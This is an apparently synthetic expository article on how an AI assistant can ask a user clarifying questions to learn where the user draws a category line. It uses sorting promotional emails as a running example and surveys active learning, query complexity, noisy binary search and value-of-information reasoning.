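# Asking a user questions to find where they draw a category line

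## What it means to find where a user draws a category line

People often instruct an AI system by naming a category, such as promotional emails, toxic comments or duplicate photos. Most items clearly belong or don't belong in the category, but some are unclear, and two people who use the same name for the category may classify those differently. One remedy is for the system to ask the user a few questions before it acts. Researchers in machine learning and in decision analysis have worked for decades on how to choose such questions and when to stop asking them.

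Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete the promotional emails from a mailbox of four hundred messages. Most are easy to sort. The assistant should delete a shoe shop's notice of a 48-hour sale and keep a letter from the user's sister, and it doesn't need to ask about either. But the mailbox also holds a receipt for headphones with a 10% coupon at the bottom, this week's issue of a newsletter the user pays for, and an appeal from a charity the user once gave to. The user's satisfaction depends on how the assistant handles these messages. If the headphones break and the receipt is gone, the user won't care that the assistant sorted every sale notice correctly.

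Looking up the word does not help much. In Britain, the ICO's *Identify direct marketing*, the data-protection regulator's guidance for senders, includes fundraising and campaigning in direct marketing, so the charity appeal counts. In the United States, the FTC, the consumer-protection agency, enforces a law on commercial email that covers messages whose primary purpose is to promote a commercial product or service. A bare request for donations sells nothing, so it seems to fall outside. The receipt with the coupon mixes two kinds of content, and the US test again depends on its primary purpose. Kelley Drye's *FTC Assesses Primary Purpose of Emails in CAN SPAM Enforcement*, a law firm's note, calls this a "fuzzy concept" that depends on how a consumer views the email. These definitions exist to regulate senders, so a user tidying a mailbox can draw the line anywhere.

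In machine learning, a *concept* is a rule that sorts every case into "in the category" or "not in the category". The *boundary*, or line, separates the cases a user puts in the category from those they leave out. A *borderline case* lies near the boundary, either because this user finds it hard to classify or because other people classify it differently. If this user is sure that charity appeals are promotional, and the case is borderline only because other users are just as sure that they are not, one question is enough to learn this user's answer. With the newsletter, the user may be unsure and may give another answer next week. Users also revise a category as they see more cases, which researchers call *concept evolution*.

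### Narrowing the readings by hand

Suppose the assistant considers five things the user might mean.

| Reading of "promotional" | Receipt with coupon | Paid newsletter | Charity appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mail whose main purpose is to sell something | keep | keep | keep |
| B. Mail that carries any discount or offer | delete | keep | keep |
| C. Mail whose main purpose is to win customers or supporters | keep | keep | delete |
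| D. Mail that carries any offer or any request for money | delete | keep | delete |
| E. Mail that goes out to a whole mailing list | keep | delete | delete |

These five readings are the *hypothesis space*, the set of concepts the system thinks the user might mean. All five fit the instruction, and under all five the system would delete the shoe sale and keep the sister's letter, so a hundred more examples like these would not separate them. This situation, in which several concepts fit everything the user has said or shown, is called *inductive ambiguity*.

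The assistant asks about the charity appeal, and the user says to delete it. Readings A and B would have kept it, so the assistant drops them. C, D and E remain and form the *version space*, the set of hypotheses consistent with every answer so far. The assistant then asks about the receipt, which the user wants to keep, and this rules out D. C and E differ over the newsletter, so the assistant asks about that next. The user wants to keep it too, which leaves only C. The assistant can now apply C to messages it never asked about, deleting a political party's campaign letter and keeping a delivery notice with a small advert in the footer.

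The order of the questions mattered. Had the assistant asked about the newsletter first, the same answer would have ruled out only E and left four readings. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, calls the cases that the surviving hypotheses sort differently the *region of uncertainty*. A question about any case outside that region rules out nothing. The region also depends on what is in the mailbox. If this user had no paid newsletter and no similar bulletins, C and E would delete exactly the same messages, and the assistant could stop after two questions. There is a body of mathematics on *query complexity*, the number of questions needed to learn a concept to a given accuracy.

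A single wrong answer can make this strict elimination fail. If the user misreads the first question and says to keep the appeal, the assistant permanently discards C. The method also requires the right concept to be on the list. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which gave the field its standard catalogue of questions, explicitly assumes this, but real users can easily violate the assumption. Someone who deletes every charity appeal except the one from the local hospice fits none of the five rows. If the appeal in the first question came from another charity, the assistant would settle on C without any sign that something was wrong.

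### Kinds of question

Each question so far has been a *membership question*, also called a label query. It shows one case and asks whether that case belongs, as in "Should I delete this receipt from the headphone shop?" The question is concrete and quick to answer, and the answer gives one bit of information, yes or no.

A *comparison question* has the user choose which of two cases belongs more clearly in a category, such as "Which is more promotional, the charity appeal or the receipt with the coupon?" In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) model the category as a hidden score, with every case above zero inside. Cases that score 10 and 1,000 are both in the category, but the second belongs more clearly. Their example is a restaurant recommender, which can ask whether a customer liked one restaurant or which of two the customer liked more.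 The answer to a comparison question ranks the two cases but doesn't show where zero lies. The user may think the appeal is more promotional than the receipt and still want to keep both. Comparison questions also make sense only when the cases have some natural order, and it isn't obvious that a newsletter and a receipt do.

The assistant can instead ask a *yes/no question about a feature*, such as "Does a discount code make an email promotional?" One answer may sort dozens of messages. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes a similar question, the region query, which asks about every case that meets some stated conditions. The risk is that the user says yes while thinking of sale notices, and the headphone receipt gets classified as promotional too.

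An *open question*, such as "What makes an email promotional for you?", leaves the form of the answer to the user. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, expect such questions to bring out the broadest information, but say they may be too general or too hard to answer. Many people would reply "adverts", which rules out none of the five readings.

Finally, the assistant can offer *a choice between two stated definitions*: "Do you mean mail whose main purpose is to sell, or any mail with an offer in it?" This question descends from Angluin's equivalence query, in which the learner states a complete definition and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a case the definition sorts wrongly. In Angluin's poker example, the learner has to work out when one hand beats another. The learner proposes "the first hand contains two or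 three cards of equal value", and the teacher says no and gives the counterexample of a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand fits the definition but loses.

Angluin doubts that a human expert would answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggests instead drawing random cases, having the expert classify them, and checking whether the definition gives the same answers. An assistant could do this with twenty messages from the mailbox. Choosing between two definitions is easier still, because the user only has to say which is closer. However, both may be wrong, and the question gives the user no obvious way to say so.

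### Acting without asking

For most of the mailbox, asking is the wrong thing to do, and even for the borderline messages there are other options.

The assistant can guess from what most people mean. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) represent this guess as a probability distribution over what a new user wants, which the system estimates from a population of similar people. If nine users in ten keep their receipts, an assistant that keeps them without asking is right nine times in ten. Chajewska and colleagues also give a warning example from medicine, in which clinicians who used one "universal" set of preferences for every patient recommended prenatal testing to all women over 35, advice that rarely suits all of them.

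A system can also look at past behaviour. Settles points out that people provide some labels without being asked, for instance when they flag a message as spam or give a film five stars. A user who opens a newsletter every Sunday probably doesn't consider it junk. Other habits are harder to interpret. Someone who deletes receipts the day after they arrive may consider them junk, or may have already copied the amounts into a spreadsheet.

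A more cautious assistant acts only on the clear cases, deleting the sale notices and leaving the doubtful messages where they are. In research on classification, this is called the reject option. The classifier assigns no class when it is too uncertain, and the designer can set a penalty for that alongside the penalty for each kind of error. The drawback here is that the user still has to deal with the doubtful messages by hand, and those may be the ones the user most wanted help with.

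The assistant can also act reversibly and accept correction, for example by moving everything it takes for promotional into a folder that empties after thirty days. This works well for users who check the folder. Someone who trusts the assistant doesn't check, so a receipt moved there by mistake is still lost, only a month later. Reversal can also come too late to help. An assistant that hides a comment by mistake can restore it an hour later, but by then the conversation has moved on.

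The user could write a fuller instruction at the start or mark a batch of examples, but Li and colleagues object that both put the burden on the user, who has to foresee the awkward cases. The ambiguity arose because people who type "delete the promotional emails" are not thinking about headphone receipts. An assistant can also mix these methods by guessing about receipts, asking about charities, and putting all the emails in a folder in case either was a mistake.

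### Where the methods come from

Tom Mitchell introduced the version space in the early 1980s to keep track of every rule that fits the examples so far. Learners of that period usually took examples in whatever order they came, whereas Angluin's learner chooses what to ask. The formal setting has a universe *U* of cases, a list of subsets *L₁, L₂, …* that the concept might be, and the unknown subset *L\** that it actually is. The learner asks questions of fixed types, and a teacher always answers them correctly. In the mailbox example, *U* is the set of all possible messages and each row of the table is one *Lᵢ*.

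Active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person labels, was developed because labelling can be slow and expensive. Settles cites an estimate that marking the words in one minute of recorded speech takes ten minutes. Early active learners invented their own examples to ask about, as Angluin's theory allows. When Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters and human labellers, many of the invented images were hybrids that resembled no character. Much of the later work used real examples instead. A stream-based learner sees examples one at a time, such as mail as it arrives, and decides whether to ask about each. A pool-based learner ranks a whole collection, such as last year's mail, and asks about the most useful example.

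Preference elicitation comes from decision analysis, where an analyst advises one person on one decision and needs to know how much that person cares about each possible outcome. The classic question is the standard gamble, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The person chooses between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The analyst varies *p* until the person no longer minds which they get. People find these questions hard, and many give inconsistent answers. Chajewska and colleagues therefore ask only the question with the greatest *value of information* at each step (how much asking it is expected to improve the final action) and stop once the expected loss from acting now is small enough.

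Analysts in this tradition have a different goal from Angluin's. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the interview as a series of decisions under uncertainty. It starts from the observation that a good decision rarely requires full knowledge of what someone wants, because some outcomes cannot occur in the case at hand and others hardly affect the choice. An assistant cleaning up one mailbox only needs to know which of its four hundred messages the user would consider promotional. An assistant that will filter the user's mail for years needs to know much more about what the user means by promotional email.

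Language models widened the range of questions a system can ask. Li and colleagues classify the older methods by whether the system adapts its questions to earlier answers, and whether the user can write freely or only label examples. Active learning adapts its questions but only lets the user label examples, while a written prompt lets the user write freely but the system asks nothing back. In their own method, *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), which they tried out with human participants, a language model reads the conversation so far and writes the next question in ordinary words. The model can invent examples instead of picking them from a pool. For instance, it can make up a receipt in which adverts fill half the page, ask about that, and then ask about adverts in general. The emails it invents are also readable, unlike the invented characters of 1992.

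Kane and colleagues note that a learner free to ask any question could, in theory, halve the set of hypotheses every time, but that the questions have to suit the person who answers them. A pool-based learner ranks its candidate questions by an explicit measure of usefulness, whereas a language model given a general instruction to ask something informative may produce a fluent, sensible question to which every likely answer leaves the set of hypotheses unchanged.

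### The trade-off

Li and colleagues express the goal as a quantity to make as small as possible, on average over users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here *f* is the user's way of sorting cases, *s* is everything the user has told the system, and *f̂(s)* is the way of sorting that the system derives from *s*. *C* is the user's effort, perhaps measured in words typed. *A* is the average gap between the system's verdicts and the user's. The paper's term for *A* is "alignment", but it has to measure disagreement because the goal is to minimize the total. The weights α and β set how much effort and disagreement each count toward the total.

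If an assistant asks about all four hundred messages, *A* is zero as long as the user answers consistently, but the user would have been quicker alone. If it asks nothing, *C* is zero and *A* depends on its guesses. The *question cost* is the time, effort and annoyance that a question imposes on the user, measured in the same units as the cost of a mistake so that a single question can be compared with the mistakes it might prevent.

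The harm from a mistake and the burden of a question both vary. Deleting a message the user wanted is usually worse than keeping one they did not, and a receipt for headphones under warranty matters more than one for a sandwich. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* allows for both patterns by letting error costs depend on the class or the individual case. It also lets the cost of an answer vary with the question and the person answering, and warns that a constant stream of questions of the same type may annoy people. By that reasoning, the fifth question about a receipt is more of a burden than the first, even if both take four seconds to answer.

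## Mathematical results on how many questions are needed

The number of questions the system needs, and so the burden of asking them, depends on the kind of category. Some kinds need very few questions even when there are thousands of cases, while others need almost as many questions as there are cases.

### One cut-off

Suppose the assistant can rank 1,000 emails from least to most promotional, and the user wants to delete everything above some point in the ranking. To find that point, the assistant first asks about emails 1 and 1,000. If the user would treat both the same way, everything in between gets the same treatment and two questions are enough. Otherwise the assistant uses *binary search*, asking about the email in the middle, dropping the half that cannot contain the point, and repeating.

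Suppose a mailbox has 1,000 emails and the line falls between emails 612 and 613. The user keeps email 500, so the line is above it. The user then deletes 750 and 625 and keeps 562, which leaves 62 emails in doubt. Six more questions, about 593, 609, 617, 613, 611 and 612, give the assistant the exact line. The total of ten questions is within the limit of log₂(*n*) + 2 that Kane and colleagues give for *n* cases, which is about twelve for 1,000 emails. No other way of asking yes/no questions can do much better. The line has 1,001 possible positions, and nine yes/no answers have only 512 possible patterns, so nine questions cannot always tell the positions apart. Doubling the size of the mailbox adds one question.

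Often the assistant doesn't need the exact line, only one that sorts no more than a share ε of emails wrongly. If the user labels emails picked at random, the line must lie between the most promotional email the user kept and the least promotional one the user deleted. With *m* labels, roughly 1/*m* of the mail falls in that gap, so getting the error down to ε takes about 1/ε labels. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, points out that the assistant could instead collect the same *m* emails without labels and run a binary search on them, which takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 1% takes 100 random labels or 7 chosen ones, and an error of 0.1% takes 1,000 or 10.

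### Two features

Ranking everything by one score is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the assistant plots each email on a plane using two numbers, how much of it is sales content and how well the user knows the sender. The user's category is everything on one side of some straight line, a region called a half-plane. In the worst case, moving from a single cut-off to a half-plane removes the whole advantage of choosing the questions.

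Dasgupta's proof puts *n* emails on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, or it can miss the circle altogether. So the user might want to delete exactly one email, or none. If the assistant asks about email 7 and the user says to keep it, that rules out only the possibility that email 7 is the one to delete. If the user wants to delete nothing, every answer will be "keep", and the assistant has to ask about all *n* emails before it can be certain. For 1,000 emails that means 1,000 questions, compared with twelve for a single cut-off. Even if the assistant may get *k* emails wrong, a similar construction shows that it still needs a number of questions of order *n*/*k*.

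In a second paper, *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), Dasgupta draws these hypotheses as a star, with "delete nothing" at the centre and a spoke leading to each of the others. Each question cuts off one spoke.

A lot of that effort goes into checking. An assistant that guessed "delete nothing" at the start would have been right, but it still asks 1,000 questions to make sure. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a result by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan that the negative results no longer hold if the learner only has to find a good rule and doesn't have to know that the rule is good. For any fixed distribution of cases, some active method then eventually does better than labeling randomly chosen cases, on every nontrivial concept. This is less useful to an assistant about to delete mail, because it has to decide when to stop asking and wouldn't know whether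 it had asked enough.

The star is also an extreme case because its categories contain almost nothing. Dasgupta's 2005 paper gives a simple method for categories of less lopsided sizes. The assistant asks about random emails until it finds one to delete and one to keep, then runs two binary searches around the circle to find where the user's line crosses it. If a fifth of the mail is promotional, it takes about five random questions to find a promotional email, and each search adds at most ten or so. If only two emails in 1,000 are promotional, the random stage alone takes hundreds of questions. The number of questions is of order log *n* when averaged over all the ways a straight line can divide the circle.

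The average number of questions can still be high, though. Dasgupta also showed that if the user has picked out five of the 1,000 emails with no pattern, every strategy needs at least 125 questions on average, an eighth of the mailbox. Asking questions saves effort only to the extent that the answer about one email helps predict the answers about others.

When the difficulty lies in finding a first example, the assistant can ask the user for one. Suppose a user wants to clear out everything about last year's house move, which forms a single stretch when the mail is in date order. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) note in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* that learning such a stretch takes about 1/ε membership questions, but only about log(1/ε) once the user has supplied one email from inside it, because two binary searches then find the ends. Their practical example is a filter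 for hate speech. A random batch of text is unlikely to contain any, but a person with a search engine finds some at once. Searching is more work for the user than answering yes or no, so their algorithm uses it sparingly. If the category consists of *k* separate stretches, the algorithm makes at most *k* + log₂(1/ε) search requests and otherwise asks membership questions.

### Splitting the hypotheses evenly

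Binary search works because each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. *Generalized binary search* extends this idea to hypotheses that don't fall in order along a line. It assigns each hypothesis a probability and always selects the question that comes closest to splitting the remaining probability in half.

In the mailbox with five readings of "promotional", the charity appeal and the receipt each split the readings three to two, and the newsletter splits them four to one. If all five readings are equally likely, the method therefore starts with the appeal or the receipt and needs 2.4 questions on average, compared with 2.6 when starting with the newsletter. But if the assistant gives a probability of one half to the reading "any mail sent to a whole mailing list" and one eighth to each of the other four, the newsletter becomes the best first question.

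The rule is greedy, meaning that it looks only one question ahead. Dasgupta's 2004 paper proves that this costs a limited amount. If the best possible strategy needs *Q\** questions on average, the greedy rule needs at most

4 · *Q\** · ln(1/π_min)

where π_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For the five readings the formula allows about 15 questions, which is no help when there are only three doubtful emails to ask about. It becomes informative when there are very many hypotheses and the best strategy is short. Karbasi, Ioannidis and Massoulié (2012), in *Comparison-Based Learning with Rank Nets*, quote a tighter version by Golovin and Krause, in which the multiplier is one plus the logarithm of 1/π_min.

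Because the greedy rule looks only one question ahead, it can still take many more questions than the best strategy. It passes over some questions that remove few hypotheses themselves but leave a group that later questions split very quickly. Dasgupta constructs a family of examples in which the hypotheses have very unequal probabilities. With 41 hypotheses, the best strategy averages under three questions and the greedy rule averages at least ten.

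Hyafil and Rivest showed in 1976 that finding the best tree of questions is NP-complete, as *Finding optimal measurement sequences for broken or constrained measuring devices* (2026) recounts, so nobody expects a method that computes the best strategy quickly for every large problem. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, extend the greedy approach to data that no hypothesis fits perfectly. Their method stays within a factor of order log|*H*| of the best possible number of questions, where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses, and they prove that improving on that factor is NP-hard in general.

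Generalized binary search can only choose from the questions available to it. On the circle, every membership question splits the hypotheses *n* to one, so even the best available split is very uneven. Allowing arbitrary yes/no questions solves this problem. The assistant could ask "Is there anything you want deleted among these 500?", then ask the same about 250, and keep halving until it finishes in about ten questions. Twenty arbitrary questions can separate a million hypotheses, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. But a user who has to read 500 emails to answer one question saves no effort, so Kane and colleagues looked for a kind of question that people can answer and that still avoids the problem on the circle.

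### What comparison questions add

They chose the comparison question, which in the plane asks which of two emails lies closer to the user's line. If the user would delete both emails, this amounts to asking which is the less clear case. The answer shows in which direction emails become less promotional, even among emails the user would delete, which membership questions cannot show.

Each round of their algorithm for half-planes goes as follows.

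1. Pick 30 of the unsorted emails at random and ask the user whether to delete each one.
2. Use comparison questions to find the email closest to the line among those the user would delete. Call it *q*. Find the closest among those the user would keep, and call it *v*.
3. Draw the tightest convex outline around the sampled emails to delete. Two of its edges meet at *q*. Extend them to form a cone with its tip at *q*, and build a second cone at *v* from the emails to keep.
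4. Mark every email inside the first cone "delete" and every email inside the second "keep".
5. Start again with the emails outside both cones.

A round takes at most 60 questions, 30 of each kind. The labels from step 4 are certain. Let *f* be the user's score, which is zero on the line and rises at a steady rate on the "delete" side. The two edges at *q* lead to two other emails to delete, *p* and *r*. Both score at least as high as *q* because *q* is the closest to the line. Any point in the cone can be written as *q* + *a*(*p* − *q*) + *b*(*r* − *q*), with *a* and *b* zero or more. Its score is *f*(*q*) + *a*(*f*(*p*) − *f*(*q*)) + *b*(*f*(*r*) − *f*(*q*)), which can't be lower than *f*(*q*). So any email in the cone belongs on the same side as *q*.

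Six of the 30 emails are enough to determine the two cones, and Kane and colleagues use this to show that a round sorts at least half of the remaining emails with probability at least one half. The expected number of rounds is therefore at most about 2 log₂ *n*, and the number of questions is of order log *n*, but the constants are large. For 1,000 emails the bound is about 20 rounds and 1,200 questions, which is more questions than emails. For a million emails it is about 2,400 questions. These bounds cover the worst placement of the points, and a real run might need far fewer questions, but for someone with a few hundred messages the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving over labeling every one.

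With a third feature the guarantee collapses. Kane and colleagues construct *n* points in three dimensions for which any algorithm needs a number of questions of order *n*, even with comparisons. Suppose a user wants to delete only email *i*, and scores email *j* as

10^*j* · (1 − 2(*j* − *i*)²)

This is positive when *j* equals *i* and negative for every other email, so the categories form a star again. The score is a weighted sum of three features of the email, 10^*j*, *j*·10^*j* and *j*²·10^*j*, which is why three dimensions are enough. The factor 10^*j* grows so quickly that email 1 is always closest to the boundary, email 2 next, and so on, whichever email the user wants to delete. Every user therefore gives the same answer to each comparison, so the assistant learns nothing from the answers.

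But that worst case requires the thousandth email to have a feature with about a thousand digits. Real descriptions of emails don't have such features, and Kane and colleagues show that ruling them out restores efficiency. If each email can be described in *B* bits, the number of questions is of order *B* log *n*, up to smaller logarithmic factors. For emails described by *N* yes/no features, roughly *N*² questions are enough to classify all 2^*N* possible emails, whereas the number of membership questions needed on their own is exponential in *N*.

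A wide *margin* also keeps the number of questions low. The margin γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest case. If no case lies further than ρ from the origin and there are *d* features, the number of questions is of order *d* · log(ρ/γ) · log *n*, again up to smaller factors. A wide margin means that the user has no near-borderline cases, but questions are needed mainly when there are some. However, the number of questions depends only on the logarithm of the margin, so a nearest case a thousand times closer to the boundary adds only about ten to the factor log(ρ/γ). The number of features matters more. With as many features as emails, the assistant has to ask about nearly every email even when the margin is wide.

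All these results depend on the *inference dimension*, the smallest number *k* such that, among any *k* cases, at least one can always be inferred from the answers about the others. For a single cut-off it is three. Given three emails in order, if the user treats them all alike, the answers about the outer two settle the middle one. If the user keeps the first and deletes the other two, the answers about the first two settle the third. The remaining patterns work in the same way. For half-planes with comparisons the inference dimension is five, and for three features without restrictions it is infinite.

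Kane and colleagues prove that order *k* log *k* · log *n* questions are always enough, and that some set of *k* cases needs order *k*. As a result, the number of questions grows like log(1/ε) when the inference dimension is finite and like 1/ε when it is infinite. With membership questions alone, the inference dimension reduces to the *star number*, which *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses to characterize how many labels the hardest concepts need when there is little noise.

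### When the user answers wrongly

So far, every answer has been correct. In the search for the line between emails 612 and 613, suppose the user misreads email 500 and says to delete it. The assistant then searches below 500, the user correctly keeps every email it asks about, and the search ends between 499 and 500. The assistant deletes 113 emails that the user wanted, even though none of the answers contradicted each other. A mistake on the last question would have misclassified only one email. Mistakes on early questions do more damage, but those questions tend to be about emails far from the line, which people should find easier to judge.

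If each of the twelve answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve are right is only 28%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises that to about 90%, but requires 60 questions.

*Probabilistic bisection* needs fewer questions. *Bayesian Binary Search* (2024) traces the idea to Horstein in 1963. The assistant gives every possible position of the line a probability, asks about the email at the median, and then adjusts the probabilities without setting any to zero. With a 10% error rate, a "keep" at email 500 multiplies the probability of every position above it by 1.8 and of every position below it by 0.2. If the answer was wrong, the true position becomes less probable, but later answers can raise its probability again.

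Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, analyze how many questions are needed when answers can be wrong. An answer that is wrong with probability *p* carries at most 1 − *H*(*p*) bits of information, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Finding one position among *n* takes log₂ *n* bits, so the main term in the number of questions is log₂ *n* / (1 − *H*(*p*)).

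| Chance that an answer is wrong | Bits per answer | Questions for 1,000 emails (main part) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 343 |

Being confident in the result takes more questions. For a 10% error rate and 90% confidence, a bound by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which Gretta and Price quote, gives about 31 questions on average, half as many as asking each question five times. At a 40% error rate, every method needs too many questions to be practical.

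A fixed error rate models people poorly, because a user will almost never hesitate over a shoe sale but may well hesitate over a receipt with a coupon. Gretta and Price use a more realistic model from Karp and Kleinberg (2007). Each email has its own probability that the user says "delete", which never falls as the emails get more promotional, and the goal is to find a point where it is close to one half. Gretta and Price compare this to finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population. The user's line becomes a zone, and any point in the zone is an acceptable answer. Finding a point where the user says "delete" between 40% and 60% of the time takes about 340 questions in the worst case, as the last row of the table shows. In that worst case, the user wavers about every email in the mailbox. If the user wavers only near the line, answers about other emails are much more informative.

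This work also shows that results that ignore constant factors can be misleading in practice. Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms need fewer questions than plain repetition as *n* grows without limit, but Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two overtakes repetition only when *n* exceeds 10 to the power 10¹¹. In simulations, Gretta and Price's own algorithm used fewer questions than repetition from about 1,000 cases on, and 2.3 times fewer at a billion cases.

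Users can also answer comparison questions wrongly. Kane and colleagues leave these errors as an open problem, but suggest a model by Bradley and Terry in which a user comparing items with positive scores *f*₁ and *f*₂ picks the first as higher with probability *f*₁/(*f*₁ + *f*₂). For scores of 1,000 and 10, the user is right 99% of the time, and for 1.001 and 1.0001, the answer is close to a coin toss. The half-plane algorithm has to find the email closest to the line, so it can easily run into near-ties. Karbasi and colleagues study a related problem, in which a user has a target item in mind and says which of two items is more like it. They run a knockout tournament in which the user compares each pair several times and the item chosen more often advances. This finds the target with high probability as long as each answer is wrong less than half the time, independently of earlier answers.

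*Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1995) uses a model in which answers to membership questions may be wrong near the boundary but are reliable further away, and it does not try to correct the errors. For a single cut-off, if the user's answers are arbitrary within 20 places of the line and correct everywhere else, ordinary binary search still ends within 20 places of the line without repeating any questions. Two or more dimensions take more work, and the paper gives an algorithm for categories formed by the overlap of two half-spaces, such as emails that are both commercial enough and impersonal enough.

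The model's second assumption, which matters more for an assistant, is that typical examples don't come from the "fuzzy" region around the boundary. Blum and colleagues argue that a fuzzy boundary therefore need not prevent learning. This is reasonable for a spam filter that handles thousands of obvious messages a day, but a guarantee that leaves out the messages near the boundary is of little use to the user with a receipt, a newsletter and a charity appeal.

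### Where the theory stands

Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023, since updated), reviews how far these savings extend. The drop from 1/ε to log(1/ε) typically occurs only for fairly simple kinds of category and when there is little noise. Noise here includes any case where the features don't determine the label, such as when two receipts look identical to the system but the user wants only the one still under warranty. Known lower bounds rule out any such drop when noise is high.

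Zhu avoids these bounds by letting the system abstain, with a penalty slightly smaller than the expected penalty for a random guess. Where the user's answers are close to a coin toss, abstaining then scores about as well as the best possible guess, so the system doesn't have to ask more questions to work out which side is slightly more likely. With this change, Zhu's algorithm gets the exponential reduction in questions without assuming low noise. For an assistant, abstaining is the reject option, which leaves the doubtful emails to the user.

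Hanneke (2025) proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that choosing the questions helps for every class of concepts, even when no concept in the class fits the user perfectly. This had been an open question for two decades. The main term in the number of questions is always smaller than with random labels, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best concept in the class. The saving is therefore substantial if the best available rule misfiles 5% of the mail, and slight if it misfiles 40%. Because the factor stays the same however small ε gets, the result is compatible with the lower bounds that Zhu describes.

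### What the theorems assume about the user

Searching for a single cut-off works only if the system starts with the cases ranked as the user would rank them. If the assistant ranks emails by how many prices they contain but the user cares about who sent them, no cut-off in that ranking will match the user's category, though twelve questions would still produce a cut-off.

Most of these counts rely on Angluin's assumption that the hypothesis space contains the user's concept. Kane and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a person can only apply rules of limited complexity, so some fairly simple class should contain the right rule. Their argument makes it plausible that such a class exists, but a designer can't learn from it which class that is or which features it uses.

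The concept also has to stay fixed during the questioning. If someone starts by deleting charity appeals, then decides after seeing six of them to keep the ones from local groups, their answers describe two different concepts. Strict binary search cannot recover from this, because it has already discarded the half of the ranking where the new line lies. Probabilistic bisection can, but it treats the older answers as mistakes and needs enough new ones to outweigh them.

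The methods that correct errors by repetition or probabilistic bisection assume that errors are random and independent. This is roughly true when a tired user taps the wrong button, but not when a user thinks that "delete" means "archive". Asking that user the same question five times produces the same wrong answer five times, and probabilistic bisection assigns more and more probability to a line in the wrong place.

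## Decision theory on whether a question is worth asking

Even when a question would narrow down the category, whether it is worth the user's time depends on what the assistant would do differently after the answer. Decision theory measures this with the value of information, the difference between two expected losses:

VoI(*q*) = min_*a* E[*L*(*a*)] − E_*r*[ min_*a* E[*L*(*a*) | *r*] ]

Here *a* is an action, such as deleting or keeping an email, *L*(*a*) is the loss it causes, and *r* is the user's answer to question *q*. The first term is the expected loss of the best action now. The second is the expected loss of the best action after the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The assistant should ask if the difference exceeds the loss from asking the question.

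Suppose the assistant thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the user counts the receipt with a coupon as promotional. Deleting a receipt the user wanted is a loss of 30, keeping one the user wanted gone is a loss of 5, and asking a question is a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 if the assistant deletes the receipt and 0.8 × 5 = 4 if it keeps it. Without asking, it should therefore keep the receipt, even though the user probably considers it promotional. An answer that is certain to be right would reduce the expected loss from 4 to 0, which is more than the loss of 2 from asking, so the assistant should ask.

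Now suppose the loss from keeping an unwanted receipt is only 1. Keeping the receipt then has an expected loss of 0.8. Asking can reduce the expected loss by at most that amount, which is too little to justify the question, so the assistant should keep the receipt without asking.

| | Wrong keep costs 5 | Wrong keep costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from deleting | 6 | 6 |
| Expected loss from keeping | 4 | 0.8 |
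| Value of a certain answer | 4 | 0.8 |
| Question cost | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertainty about the user's view | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| What to do | ask | keep without asking |

The answer removes 0.72 bits of uncertainty in both cases. An assistant that chose questions by information gain alone would treat the two cases the same.

Information gain and value of information also peak at different probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the user counts the receipt as promotional, a certain answer is worth the smaller of 30(1 − *p*) and 5*p*. Uncertainty is greatest at *p* = 0.5, where the answer is worth 2.5. The answer is worth most, about 4.3, at *p* = 0.86, where deleting and keeping are equally good but uncertainty is only 0.59 bits. Asking is worthwhile for any *p* between 0.4 and 0.93, so a rough estimate of *p* is enough. If the penalty for a wrong keep is 1, the answer is never worth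 more than 0.97, and the assistant shouldn't ask however unsure it is.

If the user answers wrongly with probability *e*, the value of asking about the receipt falls from 4 to 4 − 10*e*. At a 20% error rate, the value is 2, which only equals the burden of asking. At 40%, the answer still carries about 0.02 bits of information, but asking has no value because the assistant can do no better than keep the receipt whatever the user replies.

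People follow roughly this rule when they take instructions. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people situations such as a bartender hearing "What drinks do you have?" When the bar had many drinks, participants more often asked what the customer wanted if the customer's taste was uncertain. When it had few, they tended to list them all. In a second experiment, participants imagined a friend telling them to get a pot from the cabinet. They were much more inclined to ask which cabinet if there were two instead of one, but a third made no further difference. They were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, though this effect was smaller. Wrong guesses had no real consequences for participants, so the results may understate how much people care about the stakes.

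### How much of the boundary matters

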